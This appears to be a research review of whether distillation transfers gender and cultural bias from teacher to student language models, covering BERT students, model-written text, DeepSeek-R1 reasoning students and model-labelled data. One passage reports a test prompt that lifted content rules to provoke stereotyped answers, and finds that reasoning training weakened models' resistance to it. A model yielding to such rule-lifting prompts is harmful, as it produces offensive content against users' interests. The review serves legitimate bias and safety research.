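Delobelle and Berendt (2022), in *FairDistillation*, were developing a method for distilling fairer models when they noticed that ordinary distillation already reduced stereotyping. They had models fill in the blank in sentences such as "___ is a doctor", using job titles with high salaries. For each job they calculated

score = log [P(he | job) / P(he)] − log [P(she | job) / P(she)],

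where P(he) is the probability of "he" when the job title is also hidden. A positive score means that naming the job favours "he", as the stereotype predicts. BERT scored 1.16 and DistilBERT −0.27. For a Dutch model and its student, the scores were 1.13 and −0.45. Delobelle and Berendt suggest that distillation may discourage a student from learning some associations, but they did not test this.

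The score leaves out any general preference for "he", so a model that favours "he" equally for every job scores 0. The Dutch student still had such a preference, ranking "he" an average of 6.66 places above "she" among its predictions for the blank, compared with 7.47 for its teacher.

A distilled model may also look fairer because it is worse at handling gender. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DIFAIR*, tested this with 2,506 sentences in which a model fills in a hidden gendered word. In 1,522 of them, nothing indicates the person's gender. In the other 984 the gender is clear, as in "The queen raised ___ hand". For each set they calculated the average gap

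|P(male word) − P(female word)|,

using the most probable word of each gender. A good model should have a small gap in the neutral sentences and a large one in the others.

DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa scored around 20 and 30 per cent better than their teachers on the neutral sentences. But on the sentences with a clear gender, both students' scores fell by more than 25 per cent. The formula does not account for which gender the model favours, so a confident wrong answer counts as a success and the students' true performance may be even worse.

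Zakizadeh and colleagues traced this to a general weakness at filling in words. When the gender was clear, BERT's first choice was a gendered word, male or female, in 80 per cent of the sentences, and DistilBERT's in 58 per cent. If a student gives all gendered words less probability, the gap between male and female words shrinks. For example, a teacher might give "he" 0.60 and "she" 0.20, and its student 0.15 and 0.05. The gap falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but "he" is still three times as probable as "she".

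This doesn't fully explain Delobelle and Berendt's result. Their score uses ratios, which stay the same when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. DistilBERT must also have linked the jobs to "he" less strongly than BERT did. It could have lost the stereotype or some of its ability to use context, and the score cannot distinguish the two.

### Why the results conflict

These BERT experiments don't include a DistilBERT trained without a teacher. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) include one in *What's Left After Distillation?*, but for a different task, classifying social media posts as toxic or not. The student matches the teacher's probabilities for the two labels rather than for words. Their measure compares how often the model catches toxic posts and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones, each between posts about gender groups and other posts, and takes the larger gap.

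The gap was 1.63 percentage points for BERT, 4.79 for DistilBERT trained on human labels alone, and 4.35 for DistilBERT trained with the teacher as well. The distilled student's gap was therefore 2.72 points larger than its teacher's (amplification), but 0.44 points smaller than it would have been without a teacher (an inheritance of −0.44). The drop in equitability from GPT-2 to its student in Gupta and colleagues' study could have a similar explanation.

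Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also tried temperatures above 1, which make both models' probabilities more even during training. At a temperature of 9, the student's gap fell to 1.28 points, below the teacher's.

Higher temperatures probably reduced the student's bias by making it resemble its teacher more closely. Softening the teacher's probabilities wouldn't remove a bias alone, because the student's probabilities are softened in the same way, so a perfect match would reproduce the teacher's original ones. In the ImageNet experiments, a teacher and student differed significantly on 314 categories at a temperature of 2 and on 86 at a temperature of 10. BERT was much fairer than the undistilled DistilBERT, so a student closer to BERT would also be fairer. If the teacher were more biased than the undistilled student, a higher temperature might make the student more biased. In other experiments,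 the improvement did not continue at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities are almost equal and contain little information.

| Study | Measure of gender bias | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Effect size for sentences about fear | 3.70 | 6.20 | Not tested |
| Delobelle and Berendt | Association of jobs with "he" | 1.16 | −0.27 | Not tested |
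| Ahn and colleagues | SEAT average | Not given | 0.992 | 0.670 |
| Mohammadshahi and Ioannou | Gap in error rates (points) | 1.63 | 4.35 | 4.79 |

The first two rows both compare BERT with DistilBERT but show opposite results, so the choice of measure explains much of the conflict. Silva and colleagues' own tests also gave conflicting results. When they compared pronouns in sentences about anger, BERT's lean towards men had an effect size of 5.29 and DistilBERT's 2.82. *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models* (Sharma, Anand and colleagues, 2023) found that DistilBERT and two other newer models were generally less biased than BERT on two collections of stereotyped sentences. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that BERT did worse overall than DistilBERT.

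Missing baselines may explain another part of the disagreement, but Ahn and colleagues and Mohammadshahi and Ioannou both included a baseline and still disagree about whether the teacher's probabilities made the student more biased. Both results could be right if the effect depends on how biased the teacher is. In the nurse example, the student's bias ended up between the text's and the teacher's, so a teacher more biased than the text increases the student's bias and a less biased one reduces it. BERT was less biased than the undistilled student at classifying toxic posts, which fits the second case. Ahn and colleagues did not report BERT's SEAT score, so their study can't confirm that a more biased teacher increases the student's bias.

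### Tests on newer models

Evidence on newer models is scarce. In *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 50 dilemmas, each a choice between a person labelled a criminal and one who was not. The ordinary chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose the criminal with average probabilities of 16.4 and 0.8 per cent. Two models of similar size, distilled from the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did so with average probabilities of 95.7 and 58.6 per cent. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that distillation brought back a bias that the larger ordinary models had lost.

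The comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation. DeepSeek's students started from versions of Qwen and Llama that lacked the training used to produce the chat versions, and this could explain some or all of the difference. The study did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself, so the teacher may not have the bias. The students also trained on text that DeepSeek-R1 had written, not on its probabilities.

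Shubham and colleagues examined students distilled from GPT-2 and from a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, but did not test them for social bias.

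## Bias passed on through text the teacher writes

Developers who want to distil a closed model usually have to train the student on text the teacher wrote. Since 2021, they have trained many students this way from GPT-3 and its successors. They rarely tested these students for bias, so most of the evidence comes from later experiments with other models.

### How selecting the text can change a bias

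The developer decides what the teacher writes about and which texts to keep, so the training text can be more or less biased than the teacher. West and colleagues, who had GPT-3 write millions of statements of everyday cause and effect, described their selection with the formula

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x) × A(x).

P_GPT-3(x) is the chance that GPT-3 writes the statement x. A(x) is 1 if a filter accepts the statement and 0 otherwise. The filter was trained on people's judgements of whether 8,000 of the statements were acceptable.

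A filter like this could change a bias without anyone intending it. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", of which 700 continue with "she" and 200 with "he". The filter rejects 10 per cent of the sentences with "she" and 40 per cent of those with "he", because the people who judged the examples found male nurses odd. That leaves 630 sentences with "she" and 120 with "he", so "she" goes from 3.5 times as common as "he" to 5.25 times. West and colleagues found that their filter did not make the statements less varied, but they report no check by gender.

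### Students of GPT-3 and its successors

West and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on GPT-3's statements and compared it with a copy trained on statements written by people. Raters accepted 81.5 per cent of the inferences from the copy trained on human statements, slightly more than from the copy trained on GPT-3's, and only 45.1 per cent of those from GPT-2 XL without either kind of training. Testing the same three models for gender bias could have shown whether GPT-3's text added any, although the two training sets also differed greatly in size.

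The bias in GPT-3's stories is a poor guide to what such a test would have found. Lucy and Bamman studied stories by davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. In West and colleagues' data, davinci wrote only the events, such as "X starts running", and a cheaper GPT-3 model called Curie wrote what follows from them. The researchers also used ordinary names in the prompts and replaced them with "X" afterwards. If Curie called Mary kind and John clever, both names would become "X" in the training text, which would link those traits to gender only where a pronoun remained.

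In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the same approach to make a small chatbot. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Training Meta's LLaMA 7B on this text cost less than $100. When five of the researchers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89.

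Taori and colleagues list stereotypes among Alpaca's faults, but they do not report measuring them in Alpaca, its teacher text-davinci-003, or LLaMA. They expect Alpaca to have other faults that come from both LLaMA and the training text. Alpaca did pick up at least one trait from its teacher, since its answers were similarly short.

Among student models, the closest parallel to GPT-3's stories comes from *TinyStories*, in which Eldan and Li (2023) trained models on short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories use only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. The students had between 1 and 33 million parameters, but many could write several paragraphs of fluent, consistent English.

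When Eldan and Li simply asked the teachers for stories, the results were very repetitive, even at a high temperature. Eldan and Li therefore required each story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from about 1,500 words. Given "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", for example, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily who loves to decorate her room with pretty things and runs to her mother when the thunder scares her. The random words widen the range of subjects, but the teacher's tendencies still determine whether the main character is a girl and whether she is scared.

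These students are unusually well suited to testing for inherited bias because they learned only from the stories, so a stereotype in their writing could not have come from web text. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the students' stories for grammar, creativity and consistency, but not for bias. A search found no gender audits of models trained on such stories. Such an audit is needed to connect the bias in GPT-3's stories to the claim that students inherit it.

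An audit would take fairly little compute, because most of these models train in less than a day on one graphics processor. Eldan and Li also made a version of the data in which instructions, such as a short summary, precede each story. A researcher could give a model trained on this version matched summaries, one about a girl and one about a boy, and count the differences between the stories. *Once Upon a Bias* proposes a standard for judging such differences. If nothing is known about a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow what characters can do or be. The researcher could then compare the results with those from a second copy of the model, trained on human stories.

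### Replacing human text with model-written text

Li and colleagues tested the effect of replacing part of a human-written training set with model-written text. Most of their experiments on gender used Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to name a person's profession from a short biography. The human-written biographies came from the web and described architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, half of them women. They replaced 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the 3,600 training biographies with ones that Llama had written.

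They used six kinds of prompt that they expected to produce biased text, and a neutral one:

| Kind of text | What the prompt requested |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single | A biography of a woman or man in a given profession |
| Contextual, intersectional | A biography of a person of a given age, gender and culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of a person with a given name, such as João |
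| Contrastive, single | A biography of the "outstanding" one of two colleagues, described by gender |
| Contrastive, intersectional | The same, with the colleagues' ages and cultures added |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same, with only the colleagues' names |
| Neutral | A biography of a person in a given profession |

They then tested each trained model on 1,800 other human-written biographies. Compared with training on human text alone, adding model-written text made the model better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. This happened with every kind and proportion of model-written text they tested.

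The effects were worst for contrastive text that stated the colleagues' gender and for contextual text based on a name. The name prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention a profession, so some of those biographies may not have matched the profession given as the right answer. Those mismatches would also lower accuracy, but they wouldn't explain why it fell only for women.

The researchers also had the models suggest salaries for people described in real biographies. The suggested salaries rose for both women and men after training on model-written text, but they rose more for men. The gap widened with every kind of text except contrastive implicit text.

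In the hiring test, the model chose among eight candidates with similar qualifications, given only their names. The candidates were a woman and a man from each of four cultures: Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. Spanish men's chances of being chosen rose more than Spanish women's, while the chances of Arabic men and women fell in almost every case. Neutral text produced the largest disparities.

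In a separate experiment on culture, Li and colleagues trained the model on survey questions about subjects such as politics and religion, using partly model-written data. They then had it write stories about characters with names from the four cultures. When model-written material made up 20 or 50 per cent of the data, the model used noticeably more negative adjectives for characters with Arabic names than before. It used fewer for characters with Spanish names at every share. The training data contained no stories, so bias in a student's stories need not come from stories its teacher wrote.

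To see whether the effects build up, the researchers repeated the training over several rounds, each time using half new human biographies and half neutral model-written ones. With each round, the suggested salaries rose for men and fell for women. Arabic candidates continued to lose ground. Accuracy eventually fell for men's biographies as well as women's, so the men's early advantage did not last.

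The direction of the effect depended on the model. After training on 89,600 biographies, half of them model-written, GPT-4o mini suggested lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and chose men less often for jobs. Li and colleagues think its fairness training may have made it favour historically under-represented groups. A small student of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also shifted in women's favour. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, behaved like Llama, and the salary gap generally grew with model size.

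### How far the results apply to a larger teacher

The model was usually its own teacher, so it already had the associations that shaped the text. Training could strengthen these associations but could hardly introduce new ones. If a small student is trained on a larger model's text, that text might contain stereotypes the student lacks, or it might be less stereotyped than the student's own.

Most of the prompts are also unlike anything a developer would use. Someone who needs training biographies, for example, has little reason to request one of the "outstanding" member of a pair. The contrastive results therefore show what biased data can do to a model, but not how much bias a teacher adds unprompted.

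The neutral prompt comes closest to ordinary use, and its effects were among the strongest in the hiring test. With this prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, but the trained model became worse at recognising women's professions.

Accuracy may have dropped because Llama described women in fewer ways than the human biographies did, so the model learned little about real women from the extra examples. Li and colleagues found that model-written and human texts had clearly different vectors under most conditions, but they did not compare the variety of the women's biographies with the men's. The drop may therefore reflect the style of model-written text as much as its stereotypes. The salary and hiring results are better evidence of social bias because those tests directly measure how the model treats women and men.

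### Three remedies

Li and colleagues tried three ways of reducing these effects. The simplest puts a warning before each model-written text, such as a sentence stating that it may contain bias. Masking replaces names with a placeholder and words such as "he" and "she" with "they". The third remedy, distribution matching, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L_align = (average vector of human texts − average vector of model-written texts)².

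The vectors come from the last layer of the model being trained. The penalty is 0 when the two averages are the same, so it pushes the model to represent both kinds of text similarly.

Matching the averages does not make the two sets of text equally fair. If a teacher describes half of the women it writes about as saints and the other half as villains, their average vector could still be close to that of ordinary women.

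| Remedy | Where it worked best | Where it worked poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Recognising women's professions, suggesting salaries | Hiring, apart from a modest gain at a 5% share |
| Masking | Shares of 5%, text with an explicit contrast between groups | Higher shares, and gender bias in general |
| Distribution matching | Salaries in nearly all cases, hiring at shares of up to 20% | Some kinds of text at a 50% share |

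Masking can leave bias in place because a biography without pronouns can still describe a nurse as gentle and a professor as brilliant. Text can sometimes even pass on a trait that it doesn't mention. With GPT-4o mini, which had become less favorable to men, masking raised the men's salaries and their share of the jobs, but a gap between men and women remained.

### Students trained on a teacher's reasoning

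Many recent student models learn from a teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. The best-studied are the small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared four of these students with ordinary chat models of the same family and size. Each model had to agree or disagree with statements such as "Rich people are smelly", and another language model judged whether the response was stereotyped. With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), 10.50 per cent of the students' responses were stereotyped, compared with 4.91 per cent for the chat models. With an "untargeted" prompt, which lifted the usual content rules and encouraged rude language without naming a group, the rates were 8.75 per cent for the students and 1.82 per cent for the chat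 models.

The figures for the chat models also include comparisons with reasoning models that developers made in other ways. The four chat models that correspond to DeepSeek's students averaged 4.5 and 1.75 per cent. The separate results in the table show a bigger problem with the averages. The number before each arrow is the chat model's percentage of stereotyped responses, and the number after it is the student's.

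| Model family and size | Ordinary prompt | Untargeted prompt | Prompt to hate a named group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 → 39 | 6 → 25 | 5 → 23 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 → 2 | 0 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| Llama 8B | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 79 → 22 |
| Qwen 14B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 65 → 54 |

With the ordinary prompt, the smallest student accounts for nearly all the difference between the students and the chat models. On average, the three larger students gave stereotyped responses 1 per cent of the time and their chat models 0.7 per cent. When the prompt told the models to hate a particular group, the students gave fewer stereotyped responses on average than the chat models, 25 per cent compared with 37.5 per cent.

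Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biased associations. But their comparison, like Aggarwal and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, leaves out DeepSeek-R1 itself and uses students that never received the chat models' extra training. These students may therefore never have had the safety training they appear to have lost.

Weak safety training fits the results better than inheritance does. All four students learned from the same teacher, but only the smallest agreed with many more stereotypes under ordinary conditions. All four did worse than the chat models on the untargeted prompt, which tests whether a model resists an invitation to be offensive. Inheritance is still possible, because a very small model may absorb stereotypes that a larger one trained on the same text would not.

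Kini and colleagues also tested four Qwen chat models further trained on reasoning examples. With the ordinary prompt, 4.46 per cent of their responses were stereotyped, compared with 4.75 per cent for the same models without that training. With the untargeted prompt, the rates were 6.85 per cent with the training and 1.75 per cent without it. Training on reasoning can evidently weaken a model's resistance to bad instructions without making it more stereotyped in normal use. To find out what DeepSeek-R1's text adds, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and another copy on reasoning from a different source, using the same problems.

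### DeepSeek's students on BBQ

Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, compared three of DeepSeek's students with chat models on BBQ. For questions without enough information, where the right answer is "unknown", they calculated

bias = |stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype| / all answers.

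For questions that give enough information to answer, their bias score is the difference in accuracy between questions whose right answer fits the stereotype and those whose right answer contradicts it. All figures are percentages, with the chat model's before the arrow and the student's after it.

| Model family and size | Accuracy without enough information | Bias without enough information | Accuracy with enough information | Bias with enough information |
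|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9 → 84.3 | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6 → 86.2 | 10.8 → 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0 → 78.9 | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7 → 90.5 | 5.4 → 7.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7 → 91.7 | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7 → 95.4 | 3.7 → 1.2 |

When the text lacked the answer, the students guessed more often than the chat models, and their guesses produced more bias. They also found the answer more often when the text contained it. Training on problems that nearly always have a solution could produce this pattern by teaching a student to commit to an answer, even if the teacher's text contained no stereotypes. Luo and colleagues warn that the students and chat models also differ in their other training.

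They then tested whether the reasoning itself was responsible by making two of the students answer immediately, with the reasoning replaced by a sentence saying it was finished. Without reasoning, the Qwen 7B student's accuracy on questions that lacked information fell from 84.3 to 26.1 per cent, and its bias rose from 6.6 to 13.1. The Llama student's accuracy fell from 78.9 to 63.6 per cent, and its bias rose from 7.9 to 9.2. When the students continued sentences from BOLD, the share of texts that GPT-4o judged free of stereotypes also fell, from 79.0 to 45.2 per cent for Qwen and from 75.5 to 58.3 per cent for Llama.

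Reasoning therefore reduced total bias, mainly by preventing wrong guesses, but the wrong guesses that remained were more one-sided. With reasoning, the Qwen student answered 15.7 per cent of these questions wrongly, and its bias of 6.6 is about 42 per cent of that error rate. Without reasoning, it answered 73.9 per cent wrongly, and its bias of 13.1 is about 18 per cent of that error rate. The calculation is rough, but the Llama student shows the same pattern, with about 37 per cent with reasoning and 25 per cent without.

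The students' written reasoning shows how some of the wrong answers arise. In one question, a grandfather and granddaughter try to book a taxi on a phone, and the model must say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The Llama student first concluded that the answer wasn't in the text, then made general remarks about older people and technology and chose the grandfather. Three people read the reasoning behind 300 wrong answers. They found that it repeated a stereotype in 85 per cent of cases and included invented or irrelevant information in 74 per cent. They did not read the reasoning behind right answers, so it is unclear how often stereotypes appear there.

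Asking the students to check their reasoning for these two faults roughly halved their bias on questions without enough information, from 6.6 to 3.3 and from 7.9 to 4.0. On questions with enough information, their accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. Other researchers have used reasoning text to train fairer models, but such text could also spread bias. If a developer trained a new student on this reasoning and kept every example with a right answer, stereotypes in the reasoning could enter the training data unnoticed.

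### Decisions with and without reasoning

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made decisions less consistent between groups. The researchers asked three models yes-or-no questions about real people's income, reoffending or failure to repay a debt, based on descriptions of them. Each description had two versions that differed only in the person's sex or race. The researchers counted how often a model answered differently for the two versions, with and without reasoning.

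One of the three models was a Qwen 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other two, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, are reasoning models from outside DeepSeek's distilled series.

| Model | Pairs of descriptions | Differences removed by reasoning | Differences created by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's student | 11,424 | 91 | 1,308 |
| QwQ-32B | 14,984 | 288 | 1,389 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14,996 | 241 | 811 |

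In total, reasoning created 3,508 differences and removed 620. It created so many more than it removed partly because there were few to remove. Without reasoning, the models gave different answers to only 688 of the 41,404 pairs. Reasoning removed 90 per cent of those differences and created new ones in about 9 per cent of the pairs that had received the same answer. The net increase was still large, from 688 pairs with different answers to 3,576.

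Most of these differences did not consistently affect one group. In 1,638 of the new cases, only the male or white version received a "yes", and in 1,870 only the female or non-white version did. Treating two otherwise identical people differently is unfair even if the errors balance out, but it isn't a systematic bias against a group. Predicting reoffending was an exception. Among the new differences on that task, DeepSeek-R1's student predicted reoffending only for the non-white version in 116 cases and only for the white version in 63. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 269 and 82.

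These results are consistent with those on BBQ. Reasoning helps a model detect when a text lacks the answer, which many BBQ questions test. Pan and colleagues' questions always required a prediction, so longer reasoning mainly created more opportunities for the two versions to diverge.

Neither study isolates the teacher's contribution. Switching off a student's reasoning doesn't undo the changes that training on DeepSeek-R1's text made to its parameters. The effect on decisions also appeared in QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, so distillation from DeepSeek-R1 can't be the only cause.

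## Bias passed on through labels the teacher assigns

In model annotation, a teacher labels existing texts, for example as hateful or harmless, and a developer trains a small classifier, the student, on the labels. The student learns to judge texts rather than write them, so the possible harm differs from that of GPT-3's stories. A hate-speech filter, for example, may delete harmless comments by one group more often than those by another.

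### Cheap labels from large models

An early test of the method used GPT-3 as the teacher. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) had it label up to 5,120 examples for each of nine tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A label for a review cost as little as 0.2 cents from GPT-3, compared with 11 cents from a person. On this task, a student trained on $1.10 worth of GPT-3's labels did as well as one trained on $27.50 worth of human labels. When the budget was ample, though, human labels produced better students.

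Students with enough of GPT-3's labels often did better than GPT-3 itself. Wang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Under certain conditions, one of which is that the student gives nearly identical texts the same label,

student's error rate ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × GPT-3's error rate,

where c is greater than 3. If c is 10, for example, the student makes at most 2/9 as many errors as GPT-3. But c cannot exceed 1 divided by GPT-3's error rate in its worst category, so the theorem applies only if GPT-3 gets fewer than a third of the examples wrong in every category. It promises nothing when a teacher is usually wrong about one of them.

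Some of the teacher's errors do reach the student. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, had GPT-4 label 1,000 texts for each of 14 tasks from published social science. They trained small models on these labels and, for comparison, on 1,000 human labels. The table gives the median results on other human-labelled texts. Precision is the share of texts flagged by the model that people also flagged, and recall is the share of texts flagged by people that the model also flagged.

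| Model | Source of training labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the teacher) | – | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT | People | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT | GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT | People | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT | GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | People | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 found most of the relevant texts but also flagged many irrelevant ones. In an early trial, for instance, it labeled political speeches as being about immigration whenever they mentioned a foreign country. The researchers corrected this by rewording the prompt. The students trained on GPT-4's labels also flagged too many texts, more than the same students did when trained on human labels. By the test for inheritance, they inherited this tendency from GPT-4.

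Flagging too much is a social bias only if it affects some groups more than others, which Pangakis and Wolken did not measure. They do warn that a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels would magnify any biases in them.

### Why a student can be more or less biased than its teacher

An invented example shows when the warning is right. A recruitment firm uses a large model to label biographies by whether they show leadership experience. They all do, so a "no" label is always a mistake. The student model learns only the most common label for each kind of biography in its training data.

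If the teacher mislabels 10 per cent of the biographies at random, about nine in ten labels are still right for every kind of biography. The student therefore learns the right labels and does not learn the teacher's errors.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 60 per cent of the women's biographies that use modest wording, such as "helped the team to". The wrong label is then the most common one for these biographies, so the student mislabels all of them and is more biased than its teacher. If the teacher had mislabelled 40 per cent, the student would have mislabelled none and been less biased than its teacher.

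More data makes both outcomes more certain. The table shows the percentage chance that the student learns the wrong label for a kind of biography.

| Teacher's error rate | 1 training example | 5 examples | 101 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| 60% | 60 | 68 | 98 |

Real classifiers usually produce a score, such as a 40 per cent chance of "no", and the developer chooses a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, a well-trained classifier behaves like the student in the example. But if the teacher mislabels 40 per cent of the modestly worded women's biographies and the firm rejects everyone who scores above 30 per cent, the firm will reject all of those women.

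The result also depends on which biographies the student can tell apart. A very small student might not distinguish modestly worded biographies of women from those of men, and so give them all the label the teacher used most often. Suppose the teacher mislabels 60 per cent of the women's biographies and 10 per cent of the men's. If there are equal numbers of both, 35 per cent of the labels are wrong and the student labels every biography correctly. If 90 per cent of the biographies are women's, 55 per cent of the labels are wrong and the student mislabels them all, including the men's.

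### Preference labels

A label can also record which of two answers is better, and the developer then trains the student to write answers like the preferred ones. The 2024 survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* lists human ratings of this kind as a possible source of bias, because they reflect the raters' subjective judgements. When a teacher model does the rating instead, its biases can enter the student's training in the same way.

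Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose, to invent another case, that a teacher compares bedtime stories about girls and picks a kind heroine over a brave one 55 per cent of the time. A common form of preference training multiplies the student's odds of writing the kind heroine by

(55/45)^(1/β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the student to its original behaviour. At β = 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times. A student that used to write the two heroines equally often would make about 88 per cent of them kind.

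### Why more data does not remove a systematic error

An annotator's answer, whether the annotator is a person or a model, can be written as a sum:

answer = truth + systematic bias + random noise.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for annotators who estimate how a group of people would judge a text. Its example is an older person guessing how young people understand the slang word "slay". The guess may be wrong because the few young people the annotator knows are unusual, or because the annotator thinks the word is violent. Asking more annotators who share these faults would average out the noise but leave the bias.

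*Residual-as-Teacher* proves a similar result for students. It constructs a class of problems in which a teacher learns from correctly labelled examples but always smooths its answers too much. The student then imitates the teacher's answers on new, unlabelled examples. The student's worst-case error never falls below a fixed amount, however many examples the teacher learns from and however well the developer tunes the student.

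The proposed remedy uses the teacher to predict the student's mistakes instead of the answers:

1. The student answers the correctly labelled examples, and the developer calculates how far off each answer is.
2. The developer trains the teacher to predict these errors.
3. The teacher predicts the student's errors on the unlabelled examples, and the student adjusts its answers to reduce them.

The developer repeats the steps until the student stops changing.

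For example, if a teacher always predicts half of the correct number and the right answer is 10, a student that imitates it learns 5, no matter how much data there is. With the new method, the teacher predicts the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 is 10 too low, but the teacher predicts an error of 5, so the student moves to 5. It is then 5 too low, so the teacher predicts 2.5 and the student moves to 7.5. After ten rounds it reaches 9.99. The teacher is still as biased as before, but its bias applies to an error that shrinks each round. If the teacher failed to detect an error at all, the error would remain.

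The method needs a sample with true labels. The sample can come from a different collection of texts, as long as the same text would deserve the same label in both. True labels are hard to obtain where social bias is involved. If the people who supplied the "true" labels also undervalued modestly worded biographies, the method would train the student to agree with them.

The new method also requires the developer to retrain the teacher in every round, which would be expensive for a large language model and impossible for someone who can only send prompts to a closed one. The paper's experiments use simulated data and photographs of ten kinds of object, and some of the teachers are small neural networks. The new method did better than plain imitation when the photographs were more heavily distorted, but slightly worse when they were lightly distorted. The experiments do not cover language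 models or social bias.

Researchers have also used a limited supply of human labels in other ways. Wang and colleagues had people relabel the examples on which GPT-3 was least confident, but this would miss a stereotype that the teacher applies confidently. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on correctly labelled examples to predict which of the teacher's labels are reliable. The network takes the teacher's internal vectors as input, so it can't be used with a closed teacher. If most of the unreliable labels concerned one group, discarding them would also leave the student with fewer examples of that group.

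### How biased the labels are

In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave four models an identity before asking them to label texts as hateful or not. For example, one prompt told the model that it was a female annotator, and another that it was not female. Changing the identity altered 1.7 to 12.4 per cent of the labels, depending on the model, identity and collection of texts. They conclude that the models have annotator bias.

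Some of these changes may be due to chance. When Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text three times with the same prompt, about 15 per cent of the texts received mixed labels, so any two runs disagreed on about 10 per cent. Nearly all the differences that Das and colleagues report are smaller than that. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the tasks were different and Pangakis and Wolken deliberately used a setting that adds randomness.

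How often Llama 3.1's labels matched human ones depended more on the kind of identity mentioned in the prompt, such as religion or disability, than on the particular identity. On the study's own collection of tweets, the labels matched about 55 per cent of the time whether the prompt said "Muslim" or "not Muslim", and about 80 per cent of the time whether it mentioned a mental disability or no disability. Developers who leave identities out of their prompts would avoid these effects, so the study provides little evidence about the bias a student would pick up from ordinary labels.

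In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) examined whose judgements the models' labels matched when prompts were written without identities. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. The datasets record the human annotators' gender and education, and three also record race.

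The models were only slightly more likely to agree with one group than another, with estimated probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to the next. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the human annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with a given annotator, partly because no label can match most annotators when they are evenly split. The choice of model and prompt also mattered more than demographics.

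Demographics made a fairly small difference to human annotators' labels too. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. The annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region explained about 8 per cent of the variation in their labels, and the content of the tweet mattered much more. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular background often failed to bring its labels closer to the human ones, and sometimes made them worse.

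Brown, Atreja and colleagues conclude that model labels are unlikely to substantially under-represent any group's views. The labels may still be unfair to the people who wrote the texts. If annotators of every background tend to mark a dialect as offensive, a model's labels can match each group's labels equally well and still be biased against the dialect's speakers.

Models can also be poor annotators for tests of bias. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tried to use GPT-3.5-Turbo to turn a survey of Jewish people into a test for antisemitism, and found the quality of its work unacceptable. Newer models may do better, but a test built on a teacher's labels could miss the same biases as a student trained on those labels.

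### Students tested for social bias

Very few researchers have trained a student on a model's labels and then measured the student's social bias, and a search found only one controlled experiment. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's study of a toxic-post classifier is similar, but the classifier learned from its teacher's probabilities for the two labels rather than from the labels themselves.

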